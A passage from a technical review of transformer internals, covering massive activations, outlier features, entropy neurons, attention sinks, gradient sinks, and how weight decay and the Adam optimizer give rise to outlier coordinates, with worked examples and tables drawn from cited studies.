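Every later block therefore receives almost the same input at these positions, a vector with two or three large entries and almost nothing else. Multiplying this vector by a weight matrix gives a fixed mixture of two or three rows of the matrix. The result is almost the same for every text, as if the model had stored it as a parameter, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as "implicit parameters". GPT-OSS fits this reading, because it has an explicit learned parameter in attention and no massive activations.

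If so, massive activations carry hardly any information past RMSNorm. Instead, they replace what the vector held about its token with a constant. For the first token, this is partly a matter of logic. Its vector can't depend on later text, so its massive activation could at most carry information about the first token itself, and nearly every token in the vocabulary produces a massive activation when it comes first.

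A constant value also helps explain the cancellation near the end. The blocks that remove the value receive a normalized copy of the stream, which no longer directly shows how large the value was. They can still write the right amount with the opposite sign because it is about the same every time.

In principle, scale information survives. If the ordinary coordinates in the example double from 1 to 2, their outputs also roughly double, from 0.029 to 0.057. But even after doubling, the 4,094 ordinary coordinates together make up well under one percent of the vector's squared length, and later layers would have to amplify them enormously to use the difference.

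### Outlier features and the learned scale

Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier features act through outlier-driven rescaling, in which the large coordinate raises the normalization denominator and so controls the size of all the other coordinates. Outlier features occur on most tokens, so they can't be wiping out the content of each one.

Their best evidence from finished models is that a small learned scale shrinks the outlier after the division. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was large on all tokens, and its learned scale differed from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. The large value still has its full effect on the denominator, but little of it reaches the next matrix.

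Qiu and colleagues proved a bound on the output's size that falls as an outlier muted by a small learned scale grows, because a larger outlier leaves the other coordinates a smaller share of the vector's length. This shows that an outlier could scale the other coordinates down, but not that the model adjusts the outlier from token to token to do so. The small learned scale could also have arisen because the optimizer's steps produced the outlier as a by-product and training then muted it to keep it from disturbing the next matrix. As further evidence, they report that most of the models they trained with the outliers blocked did somewhat worse, but they say they did not investigate why training needs the rescaling.

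The effect may also be modest. Dettmers and colleagues found outliers up to 20 times as large as other coordinates. If six of 4,096 coordinates have that size and the others have size 1, the six contribute 2,400 to the sum of squares and the others 4,090. Normalization then reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.79, about a fifth smaller than they would be without the outliers. In the massive-activation example, they fell to 0.03.

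Even so, fixed outliers of this size preserve some information about length, though less than the outlier of 640 in the earlier RMSNorm example. If the six outliers stay fixed while the ordinary coordinates double to 2, the outputs of the ordinary coordinates rise by 18 percent, from 0.79 to 0.93. Qiu and colleagues observe that these outliers don't depend on particular inputs and conclude that they probably carry no input-specific features. The outliers can still let the other coordinates keep some of their scale, but the muted learned scales don't show whether later layers use this remaining scale.

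### Neurons that lower confidence

Clearer evidence of a signal passing through the denominator comes from the end of the network. The last step of a language model normalizes the token's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce a score for each vocabulary item. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Some directions in the residual stream, which make up the unembedding matrix's effective null space, have almost no effect on any score because the matrix maps them to nearly zero.

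A feed-forward block consists of many units, called neurons, each of which writes its own fixed vector to the stream when it is active. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies a group of neurons in the last layers that write mostly into the null space. This makes the stream vector longer, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores together without raising one token's score over another's.

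For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. If a neuron adds enough in the null space to double the denominator, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The most likely token is the same, but the prediction is less confident. The paper calls these units entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

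The study measured what fraction of each neuron's output vector lies in the null space, and how much of the neuron's effect on the predictions passes through the final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the largest fractions also had the largest effects through the normalization. A distinct group of such neurons also appeared in the last layer of LLaMA2-7B.

Entropy neurons rescale activations in the same way that Qiu and colleagues propose outlier features do. Both add a large component to the normalization's denominator but have little direct effect on later computation, because the learned scale shrinks the outlier features and the unembedding matrix nearly cancels the neurons' output. However, an entropy neuron's activity depends on the text. When it becomes more active, the probabilities flatten, so the denominator of the final normalization carries information about how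 confident the prediction should be. This requires neither a massive activation nor a fixed coordinate. Entropy neurons show that networks can learn to use the denominator this way, which makes outlier-driven rescaling in earlier layers more plausible but is not direct evidence for it.

### Testing the denominator in hybrid models

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of the denominator from the effect of the large values. Hybrid models combine two kinds of attention layer. Full attention, the paper's term for ordinary attention, compares each token with all earlier ones. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less compute for long texts but loses detail.

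In these models, massive activations peak immediately before a full-attention layer and tend to fade afterwards, instead of forming one long plateau as in an ordinary transformer. In ten models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the largest value in a stretch of linear layers came directly before full attention at least 99.4 percent of the time. When Su and colleagues trained small models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, the peak moved with it. With more frequent full attention, the peaks merged into something like a plateau. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters.

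Massive activations in these models appear just before full attention. This timing fits much better with them providing a constant that full attention uses than with them mainly controlling normalization in general, because every layer has normalization, including the linear attention layers.

Su and colleagues then set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero before every full-attention layer. Averaged over six trained models, accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. It fell most on tasks that require finding something in a text. In one test with a fact hidden in a long document, accuracy dropped from 36.9 to 4.3 percent, while accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent.

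Deleting a large coordinate removes its value from later layers and shrinks the normalization layer's denominator, which enlarges all the other coordinates. To separate these effects, Su and colleagues repeated the deletion in two models while holding the denominator at its value from before the deletion. This kept the normalized values of the other coordinates unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on four retrieval tasks.

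| Condition | 340-million-parameter model | 1.3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four coordinates deleted | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Four coordinates deleted, denominator held fixed | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the smaller model, holding the denominator fixed recovered somewhat less than half of the lost accuracy, so the change in scale caused part of the loss. In the larger model, holding it fixed lowered accuracy further. In both models, removing the large values roughly halved accuracy even when the other coordinates kept their scale. This agrees with the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which full attention reads a sparse constant vector, and suggests that rescaling does not fully explain massive activations. The experiment does not directly test outlier features, because it changed only the first token.

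The controls leave some doubt. Deleting four random coordinates did almost no harm, but random coordinates have much smaller values. Su and colleagues looked for four other coordinates of comparable total size and found none in any of the 4,096 cases they checked per model. Replacing the large values with an average instead of zero still lowered accuracy to 21.9 percent in both models. But the researchers averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, most of which have no massive activation in those coordinates, so the replacement differed from the constant value that massive activations usually take. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needs the exact value for each text. In fact, texts from five domains, including mathematics, code and scientific prose, produced the same sequence of values on the first token.

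Su and colleagues also did the opposite, keeping the large values from fading between full-attention layers. Without retraining, average accuracy on the four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3 to 37.1 percent across the six models. The largest gain, from 37.8 to 42.2 percent, was in finding answers in a passage. The trained models cancelled the values early even though keeping them would have helped with these tasks. Su and colleagues suggest this is because next-token prediction rewards long-range retrieval only indirectly, where the next token depends on distant text.

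## Attention sinks and the rule that attention weights sum to one

Tokens with massive activations usually also receive most of the attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 percent of attention goes to a marker that opens every text. The marker contains no information about the text after it. The most common explanation starts from softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant.

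### How a head outputs almost nothing

The scores that softmax turns into attention weights are also called logits. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can attend to. A token's logit is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by a constant.

Many heads do a narrow job. Barbero and colleagues describe one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. After any other token it should ideally add nothing, but it can't set all its weights to zero, so it attends to the opening marker. In their example, the opening marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is small by default and large after an apostrophe. Researchers call this behaviour a no-op, the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

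Suppose a head can attend to nine content tokens, each with a logit of 0. Without a sink, each token gets 11 percent of the weight, and the head adds the average of nine irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. A sink token with a logit of 5 adds e⁵ ≈ 148 to the softmax denominator, while the nine content tokens together add 9. The sink therefore gets 148/157, or about 94 percent, of the weight.

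| Content tokens | Sink logit | Weight on the sink | Weight on all content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with logit 0 | no sink | – | 100% |
| 9 with logit 0 | 5 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 8 with logit 0, one with logit 9 | 5 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 4,000 with logit 0 | 5 | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| 4,000 with logit 0 | 11.1 | 94.3% | 5.7% |

If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about 6 percent of what it would be without the sink. A content token with a logit of 9 still gets nearly all the weight, so the sink doesn't stop the head from working. In a longer text, the sink needs a higher logit to have the same effect, and this logit grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

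A sink with a value of zero therefore acts as a gate, multiplying the ordinary softmax output by a factor between 0 and 1 without changing the relative weights of the content tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence for models with a learned sink term in the softmax denominator, and the same algebra applies to a real token with a zero value.

The sum-to-one rule explains only why the weight must go somewhere. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) points out that the residual stream matters as well. Because a head's output is added to the token's vector, keeping a good vector unchanged requires an output near zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how small the sink's value must then be. If the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, the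 output's length is at most δ and no value vector is longer than V, then the length of the sink's value is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.057, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the limit is about 0.11. A head with a strong sink can't output almost nothing if the sink's value vector is long, because the other tokens have too little attention weight to cancel the sink's contribution.

### The discovery in 2023

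Researchers had noticed the pattern by 2019 in BERT and similar models and gave it names such as "null attention". Two 2023 papers connected it to practical problems.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) studied why outliers make transformers hard to compress. More than 97 percent of the outliers they recorded in BERT occurred at separator tokens, periods and commas. The attention head linked to the worst outlier coordinate put almost all its attention weight on these tokens, and their value vectors were small. In a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the same pattern appeared at uninformative background patches.

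One proposed explanation for outlier activations is that they result from heads learning to leave a token's vector unchanged. To do this, a head needs weights near zero on everything except the sink, which requires a large gap between logits. Normalization limits the size of the head's input, so an earlier feed-forward block must produce an extreme value to make that gap possible. Because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, the gradient always pushes towards a slightly larger gap, so the outliers keep growing. This pressure probably weakens once an outlier dominates its vector, because further growth then hardly changes the logits.

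Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to let chatbots handle conversations of unlimited length. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens while running Llama-2-13B on a long book, perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

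If the first tokens are sinks, that would explain why the failure is so large. In the example with nine content tokens, deleting the sink raises the weight on content from 5.7 to 100 percent, and heads that had added almost nothing to the residual stream now add large vectors. Xiao and colleagues suggested that sinks form at the start of a text because all later tokens can attend to the first ones, which gives training more opportunities to turn them into sinks.

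### Why a massive activation makes a good sink

A sink must have a high logit for almost any query, in any text. Massive activations make this easier because normalization turns the tokens that have them into nearly the same vector, with only two or three large entries. A head therefore computes nearly the same key for these tokens in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions, although a head in LLaMA2-7B has 128. Training then only needs to give the head's queries a shared component in the direction of this key. They also found that, in a typical head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other tokens.

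Training can also easily bring the value vector close to zero without much effect on the values of the other tokens. The vector is a fixed mixture of two or three rows of the value matrix, and most other tokens have only small entries in the matching coordinates.

The head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that divided the same total attention capacity among different numbers of heads. Sinks formed in 11 percent of heads when each layer had 512 heads of 8 dimensions, in 46 percent with 32 heads of 128 dimensions, and in 52 percent with 16 heads of 256 dimensions. Massive activations help sinks form but are not essential, since sinks also formed in some of their models that had almost none.

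Attention sinks mostly appear after massive activations do. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear at the end of the second layer, and Xiao and colleagues found strong attention to the first token only after the first two layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters through training and never found a sink head in the first two layers. Gemma's apostrophe head is an exception, because it uses the opening marker as a sink in the first layer.

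*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that the variation among token vectors becomes distributed differently across directions about two to three layers before a sink forms, although how well this predicts a sink depends on the set of prompts. Changing that distribution directly, while holding the current layer's attention fixed, altered the sinks in later layers.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

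*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, March 2026) proves that softmax transformers need sinks to perform a simplified version of the apostrophe head's task. This rules out, for that task, the possibility that training produces sinks merely because they are easier to reach than other solutions that work as well. The input is a sequence of vectors. The first is a fixed marker, one at a random position is the trigger, and the others are ordinary. Three coordinates identify the type of each vector, and the rest hold random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all vectors after the marker, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

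The first theorem covers a single softmax attention layer. For any ε and δ, however small, there is an error level η such that every model with worst-case error at most η gives the first token at least 1 − ε of the attention at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, and its output must be zero. Its value vector must therefore be close to zero.
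2. Suppose that at some non-trigger position, the head keeps a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens however small the error becomes. The output must still be almost zero, so the values of those tokens must be almost zero too. They can't simply cancel each other, because the same tokens must also give zero in shorter sequences that contain nothing to cancel them.
3. Among these tokens there are two that differ clearly in one content coordinate. Place each of them in turn just before the same trigger. The two correct averages differ, but the head has erased the difference. It can still change how much weight the trigger gives itself, but this moves the output along only one direction, and the proof picks a coordinate for which that isn't enough.

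ReLU attention doesn't need a sink for this task. It replaces each negative logit with zero and divides by the number of tokens after the marker, so the weights need not sum to one. Ran-Milo gives an exact solution. If the trigger is at position 5, each of the four tokens after the marker gets a weight of 1/4. At positions without the trigger, all the weights and the output are zero. The proof for softmax also extends to any attention whose weights add up to at least some positive constant, as long as adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one.

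The theorem for several layers guarantees much less. When the trigger is at the third position or later, then with high probability at least one non-trigger position in at least one layer gives the first token at least 1 − ε of its attention. The theorem also assumes a stack of attention layers with no residual connections or feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't apply directly to a real language model.

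Both theorems assume one head per layer, and the first theorem fails with two heads. In a counterexample, at every position, the first head averages all tokens after the marker. The second head computes the same average with the opposite sign at ordinary positions, and at the trigger it attends to the marker, whose value is zero. The two outputs cancel everywhere except at the trigger, where the required average remains. Neither head has a sink at the ordinary positions.

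However, training doesn't seem to find this solution. Ran-Milo trained models with several heads and residual connections on sequences of 16 vectors. In a model with two layers and two heads per layer, every head developed a strong sink. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, the results were mostly similar, but at least one head gave the first token almost no attention. The ReLU versions had no sinks. The theorems establish that the sum-to-one rule can force a sink, and the experiments suggest that training tends to produce sinks even where cancellation between heads could replace them. These results don't show how many heads in a language model do this kind of job.

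### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that a large model needs many inactive heads to keep its tokens distinct. Attention mixes information between tokens by averaging their vectors, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. After enough layers, a model could lose the differences between words that it needs for its predictions. Attention on the first token slows this mixing because the first token can't attend to later ones and so carries no information from them.

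They derived a limit on how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

effect ≤ Cᴸ · (sum over all paths from i to j of the product of the attention weights along the path)

C is a constant that depends on the layers. Each weight is a sum over heads, with an extra term when the path stays on the same token, because the residual stream carries the vector forward. If a sink cuts all the weights between content tokens to 5.7 percent of their original values, a path with two steps between different tokens contributes about 1/300 as much. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model the change would alter them too.

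In one test, researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. But Gemma was always trained with this marker, so removing it may damage the model in other ways. In a small model the researchers trained with the marker always first, deleting it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91 to 0.05 percent and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Another small model, trained without a fixed marker, used whatever token came first as the sink. It had sinks in 65 percent of its heads and reached a normal loss of 2.70.

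If attention sinks help prevent over-mixing, larger models should have more of them, because they have more layers and heads to mix information. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink was 46 percent at 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. But larger models may also have more specialised heads that are rarely needed, which would produce the same trend even if over-mixing were not a danger.

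It also predicts more sinks after training on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common at greater lengths, while the models reached similar losses.

### A bias toward nearby words

Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead link sinks to short-range prediction. The next word often depends mainly on the last few words, but a head's attention covers the whole text. They suggest that the first token gives the head an easy place to put the weight that distant words would otherwise receive.

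To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied which positions counted in the loss. A model whose loss covers only positions 1,024 to 4,096 is not directly trained to predict words from short contexts. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave one token in the first half of a text more than 30 percent of its attention on average.

| Positions counted in the loss | Heads with a sink | Perplexity | Largest activation |
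|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 | 30,634 |

Leaving out the short contexts reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46 percent to between 1 and 13 percent, usually without raising perplexity. Massive activations grew at the same time, about tenfold in three of the four models, so they must do something other than support the sinks counted here.

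However, the researchers counted sinks only in texts of 64 tokens. In the models trained without short contexts, the loss excluded all of these positions, so training affected them only through later tokens that attend to them. The heads may still use sinks at position 3,000, where the model was trained to predict. The experiment shows that sinks at early positions depend on training at early positions, but it does not show that sinks exist mainly for short-range prediction.

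### Where the accounts fit together and where they conflict

The no-op account describes how a sink works, while the other two give possible reasons why a model benefits from it, so all three could be true of the same head. The short-range account depends on the no-op, because a sink can take up the weight when no nearby word matches. It can't favour nearby words over distant ones by itself, since softmax divides both by the same denominator. Suppose a head can attend to three nearby words and 1,000 distant ones, all with a logit of 0. Without a sink, the distant words get 99.7 percent of the weight. A sink with a logit of 10 cuts their share to about 4 percent. If the nearby words then match and their logits rise to 13, they get 98 percent despite the sink.

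Preventing over-mixing doesn't strictly require a sink either, because a head in which every token attends only to itself doesn't mix tokens. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) compares this diagonal pattern with sinks and derives Ran-Milo's single-layer theorem from a more general one. Ran-Milo's theorem concerns a head that must switch between mixing and doing nothing, so it doesn't cover a head that never mixes.

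Some sinks change the output instead of acting as no-ops. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found many sinks with values less than a fifth of the usual length, and a second group, mostly in deeper layers, with values of ordinary length. Sinks in the second group add nearly the same vector to every token, which can distribute information about the whole image. Setting the values of the first group to zero hardly changed the final vectors, but giving them ordinary values caused a large disruption. In a language model, a non-zero value on the first token mostly adds a constant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as an implicit bias. The sink is a no-op when the constant is close to zero.

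Models that process both images and text offer some further support for the no-op account. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing a sink among the image tokens shifts the attention to the sink in the text, rather than to the relevant part of the image, and leaves the answers nearly the same. This is what one would expect if the head had nothing useful to add.

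The accounts disagree most clearly about whether sinks are necessary and how they relate to text length. Barbero and colleagues argue that models need sinks to handle long contexts well, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed most sinks without raising perplexity, both by leaving out short contexts and by adding gates to the attention heads. The result with gates is compatible with Ran-Milo's theorem, since a gated head can output zero whatever its attention weights are.

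The evidence on text length is harder to reconcile. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks became more common as training texts grew longer, while in the larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, their share barely changed between 256 and 4,096 tokens. The effect may level off early, especially with twenty times as much training data. But if over-mixing were the main cause, models trained to predict only from long contexts should have had many sinks, and they had the fewest. Counting sinks in those models at positions beyond 2,048 would show whether the sinks had disappeared or only moved out of the first 64 tokens.

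## How gradients and optimizer settings produce outliers

The explanations of massive activations and attention sinks so far concern the forward pass, which computes a prediction from the text. Training also runs a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the loss to compute each parameter's gradient. A very large activation affects both passes. If it grows because of the backward pass or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), the forward pass may not need it.

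The size of massive activations is a reason to suspect that gradients or optimizer settings contribute to them. A benefit in the forward pass could explain why an activation grows until it dominates its token's vector, but it could hardly explain growth beyond that point, because further growth barely changes RMSNorm's output.

### Gradients add up at the sink

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, start from the fact that attention weights also control how gradients flow backward. A head's output at token t is a weighted average of value vectors, so changing the value vector of token s changes the output at every later token in proportion to the attention that token pays to s. The gradient at that value vector is therefore

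gradient at vₛ = aₛₛ·gₛ + … + a_Tₛ·g_T

where aₜₛ is the attention weight from token t to token s, gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t, and T is the last token.

Suppose 2,000 tokens each give the first token 80 percent of their attention. If their gradients share a common part, the first token receives about 1,600 times that part. The other tokens split the remaining attention, so each receives about 0.2 times that part on average. If the gradients are independent, they partly cancel, but the first token still receives about 36 times the size of a single gradient.

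Chen and colleagues call such a token a gradient sink. In several public models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient reaching the first token's normalized vector was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token can attend only to itself, so its query has no effect.

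Before this gradient reaches the residual stream, it passes back through RMSNorm, which shrinks it:

size of gradient before the layer ≤ (largest learned scale / RMS(x)) × size of gradient after the layer

RMSNorm's output depends only on the direction of x, and a change of a given size rotates a long vector less than a short one. The earlier example token, with extreme coordinates of 2,000 and 1,000, had an RMS of about 35. RMSNorm would divide that token's gradient by about 35, enough to offset a typical gradient sink. In the models that Chen and colleagues trained, attention amplified gradients most at the first token, and normalization also shrank them most there. The gradient in the residual stream stayed about the same size.

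### Shrinking the gradient another way

If gradient sinks cause massive activations, weakening the gradient by other means should make the activations smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where ‖v‖ is the vector's length and C is a learned constant for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If ‖v‖² is a ninth of C, the factor is 0.1. The gradient passing back through the vector also falls to 10 percent, or to 28 percent in the direction of v itself. If ‖v‖² is nine times C, the gradient hardly changes.

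In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the typical gradient at the first token from 40.3 to 5.6 times the average of its neighbours. The massive activations shrank substantially, but the attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers.

V-scale also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, which might have caused the change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used the original value vectors in the forward pass and V-scale's gradients in the backward pass. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and it kept most of its sinks. With the same parameters, this model computes exactly what the ordinary model computes, so the smaller activations must come from training. This is strong evidence that the forward pass alone does not explain massive activations.

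A 1-billion-parameter model with V-scale performed about as well as the ordinary one on standard tests. Accuracy rose from 48.3 to 62.0 percent on one test of finding the right fact among several similar ones in a text of 8,192 tokens, but results were mixed on harder tests with a single hidden fact. By contrast, deleting massive activations from hybrid models after training had badly damaged this kind of retrieval.

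Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as "adaptive regulators" of gradients. The experiment supports a causal link, but the word "regulators" also suggests that training produces these activations because they weaken gradients. The theorem shows only that a large activation would weaken the gradient, and the loss has no term that penalizes large gradients.

Gating affects the same gradients because, as Kim, Shin and Park (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, a gate on a head's output also multiplies the gradient coming back through that output. In a model with 410 million parameters, adding gates reduced the first token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average and the largest activation from 320 to 67. But the average attention to the first token also fell from 8.4 to 1.3 percent, so this comparison, unlike one using V-scale, can't separate the effect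 on gradients from the effect on sinks.

### How a massive activation grows

Chen and colleagues' theorem gives a size large enough to damp the gradient, but it doesn't limit how much further the activation can grow. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos investigated what sets the size in practice. They trained models with 51 to 380 million parameters and examined checkpoints of open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

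Which coordinates become extreme depends on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, share none of their three largest coordinates at the sink token. These coordinates are set early in training. In one version, the three that were largest at the end were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the token's squared length rose from 55 percent at step 16,000 to 99 percent at the end, mostly because the other coordinates shrank.

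Activation size depends strongly on weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. McClendon and colleagues took a 51-million-parameter model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate (the overall size of the optimizer's steps) and by 18 percent when the learning rate declined as usual. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

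They then trained models with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a lower value, roughly in proportion to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. Without weight decay, they observed no peak during the run.

A simple balance explains this pattern. Suppose that the optimizer increases the activation's size m at a rate of c/m, so that growth slows as m rises, while weight decay reduces it at a rate of λm. Growth stops when

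c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m to match the measured peaks, so the match isn't independent evidence for it. But the same form also implies that the size should grow with the square root of training time before weight decay matters much, and the weights that produce the activation did grow this way. The balance doesn't explain why the activation later shrank while these weights were still growing.

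Another test of the gradient-sink account deleted large coordinates one at a time. The gradient rose as the token's RMS fell, and their product stayed almost constant, as the formula predicts. But deleting the massive activation changed the RMS by only about 5 percent. Several large coordinates contribute to the token's overall size, which reduces the gradient.

In the 51-million-parameter model, training rebuilt the massive activation after the weights that produce it were set to zero. When the weights were doubled during the phase of decline, training reduced the activation again. Other coordinates of similar size behaved similarly, so this is probably a general effect of size. But the largest coordinate in this small model was barely larger than the next ones, so the result may not hold in large models.

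### Training settings in a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar effect of weight decay when they changed one training setting at a time in their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Change from the standard settings | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| One quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
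| Twice the learning rate | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

In these training runs, the share of heads with a sink mostly rose and fell with the quality of training, but the size of the largest activation followed neither. Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, while perplexity got slightly worse and fewer heads had sinks. Doubling the training data halved the largest activation, while perplexity improved and more heads had sinks. This suggests that the forward computation doesn't need very large activations, since larger ones should then tend to come with better predictions or more sinks.

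### Why Adam favours single coordinates

Training settings help explain how large an outlier becomes, but not why it sits in one or two coordinates. Apart from minor details of normalization, every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through full matrices. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the matrices to match would therefore give exactly the same outputs, but would normally spread a large component over thousands of coordinates.

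In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated what singles out the original axes in a 200-million-parameter model. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. When they replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all axes alike, the outliers remained and, if anything, became more extreme. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors in the forward pass weren't the cause either.

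Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. When all the blocks shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the axes the blocks used internally, but only slight outliers remained when each block had its own rotation. They concluded that the alignment with coordinates was more a side effect of training than a necessity, and tentatively attributed this alignment to Adam, the standard optimizer for language models.

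Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and changes the parameter by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Because of the division, a gradient that is always 0.001 produces about the same step as one that is always 1, while a gradient that keeps switching between 1 and −1 produces almost no step. Adam thus amplifies small gradients that keep the same sign. McClendon and colleagues saw this directly in Pythia. The gradients supporting the large coordinates were too weak to withstand weight decay by themselves, and only Adam's division made them strong enough.

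Adam does the division separately for each parameter, so its steps depend on the axes. With a steady gradient of (1, 0.1), Adam moves both parameters equally, in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (0.78, −0.64), and Adam moves in the direction (1, −1), which in the original axes is a step along the first parameter alone. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) notes that plain gradient descent would produce the same model with or without the rotation.

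He, Noci and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, where they replaced Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes that it keeps updating during training. In a 125-million-parameter pre-norm model, the switch reduced their kurtosis measure, which is 1 when all coordinates are equally large, from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. Lowering the learning rate or increasing ε also reduced outliers, but the larger ε slowed learning considerably in a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the normalization layers while keeping Adam greatly reduced outliers too, so He and colleagues attribute the outliers to the combination of Adam and the pre-norm layout.

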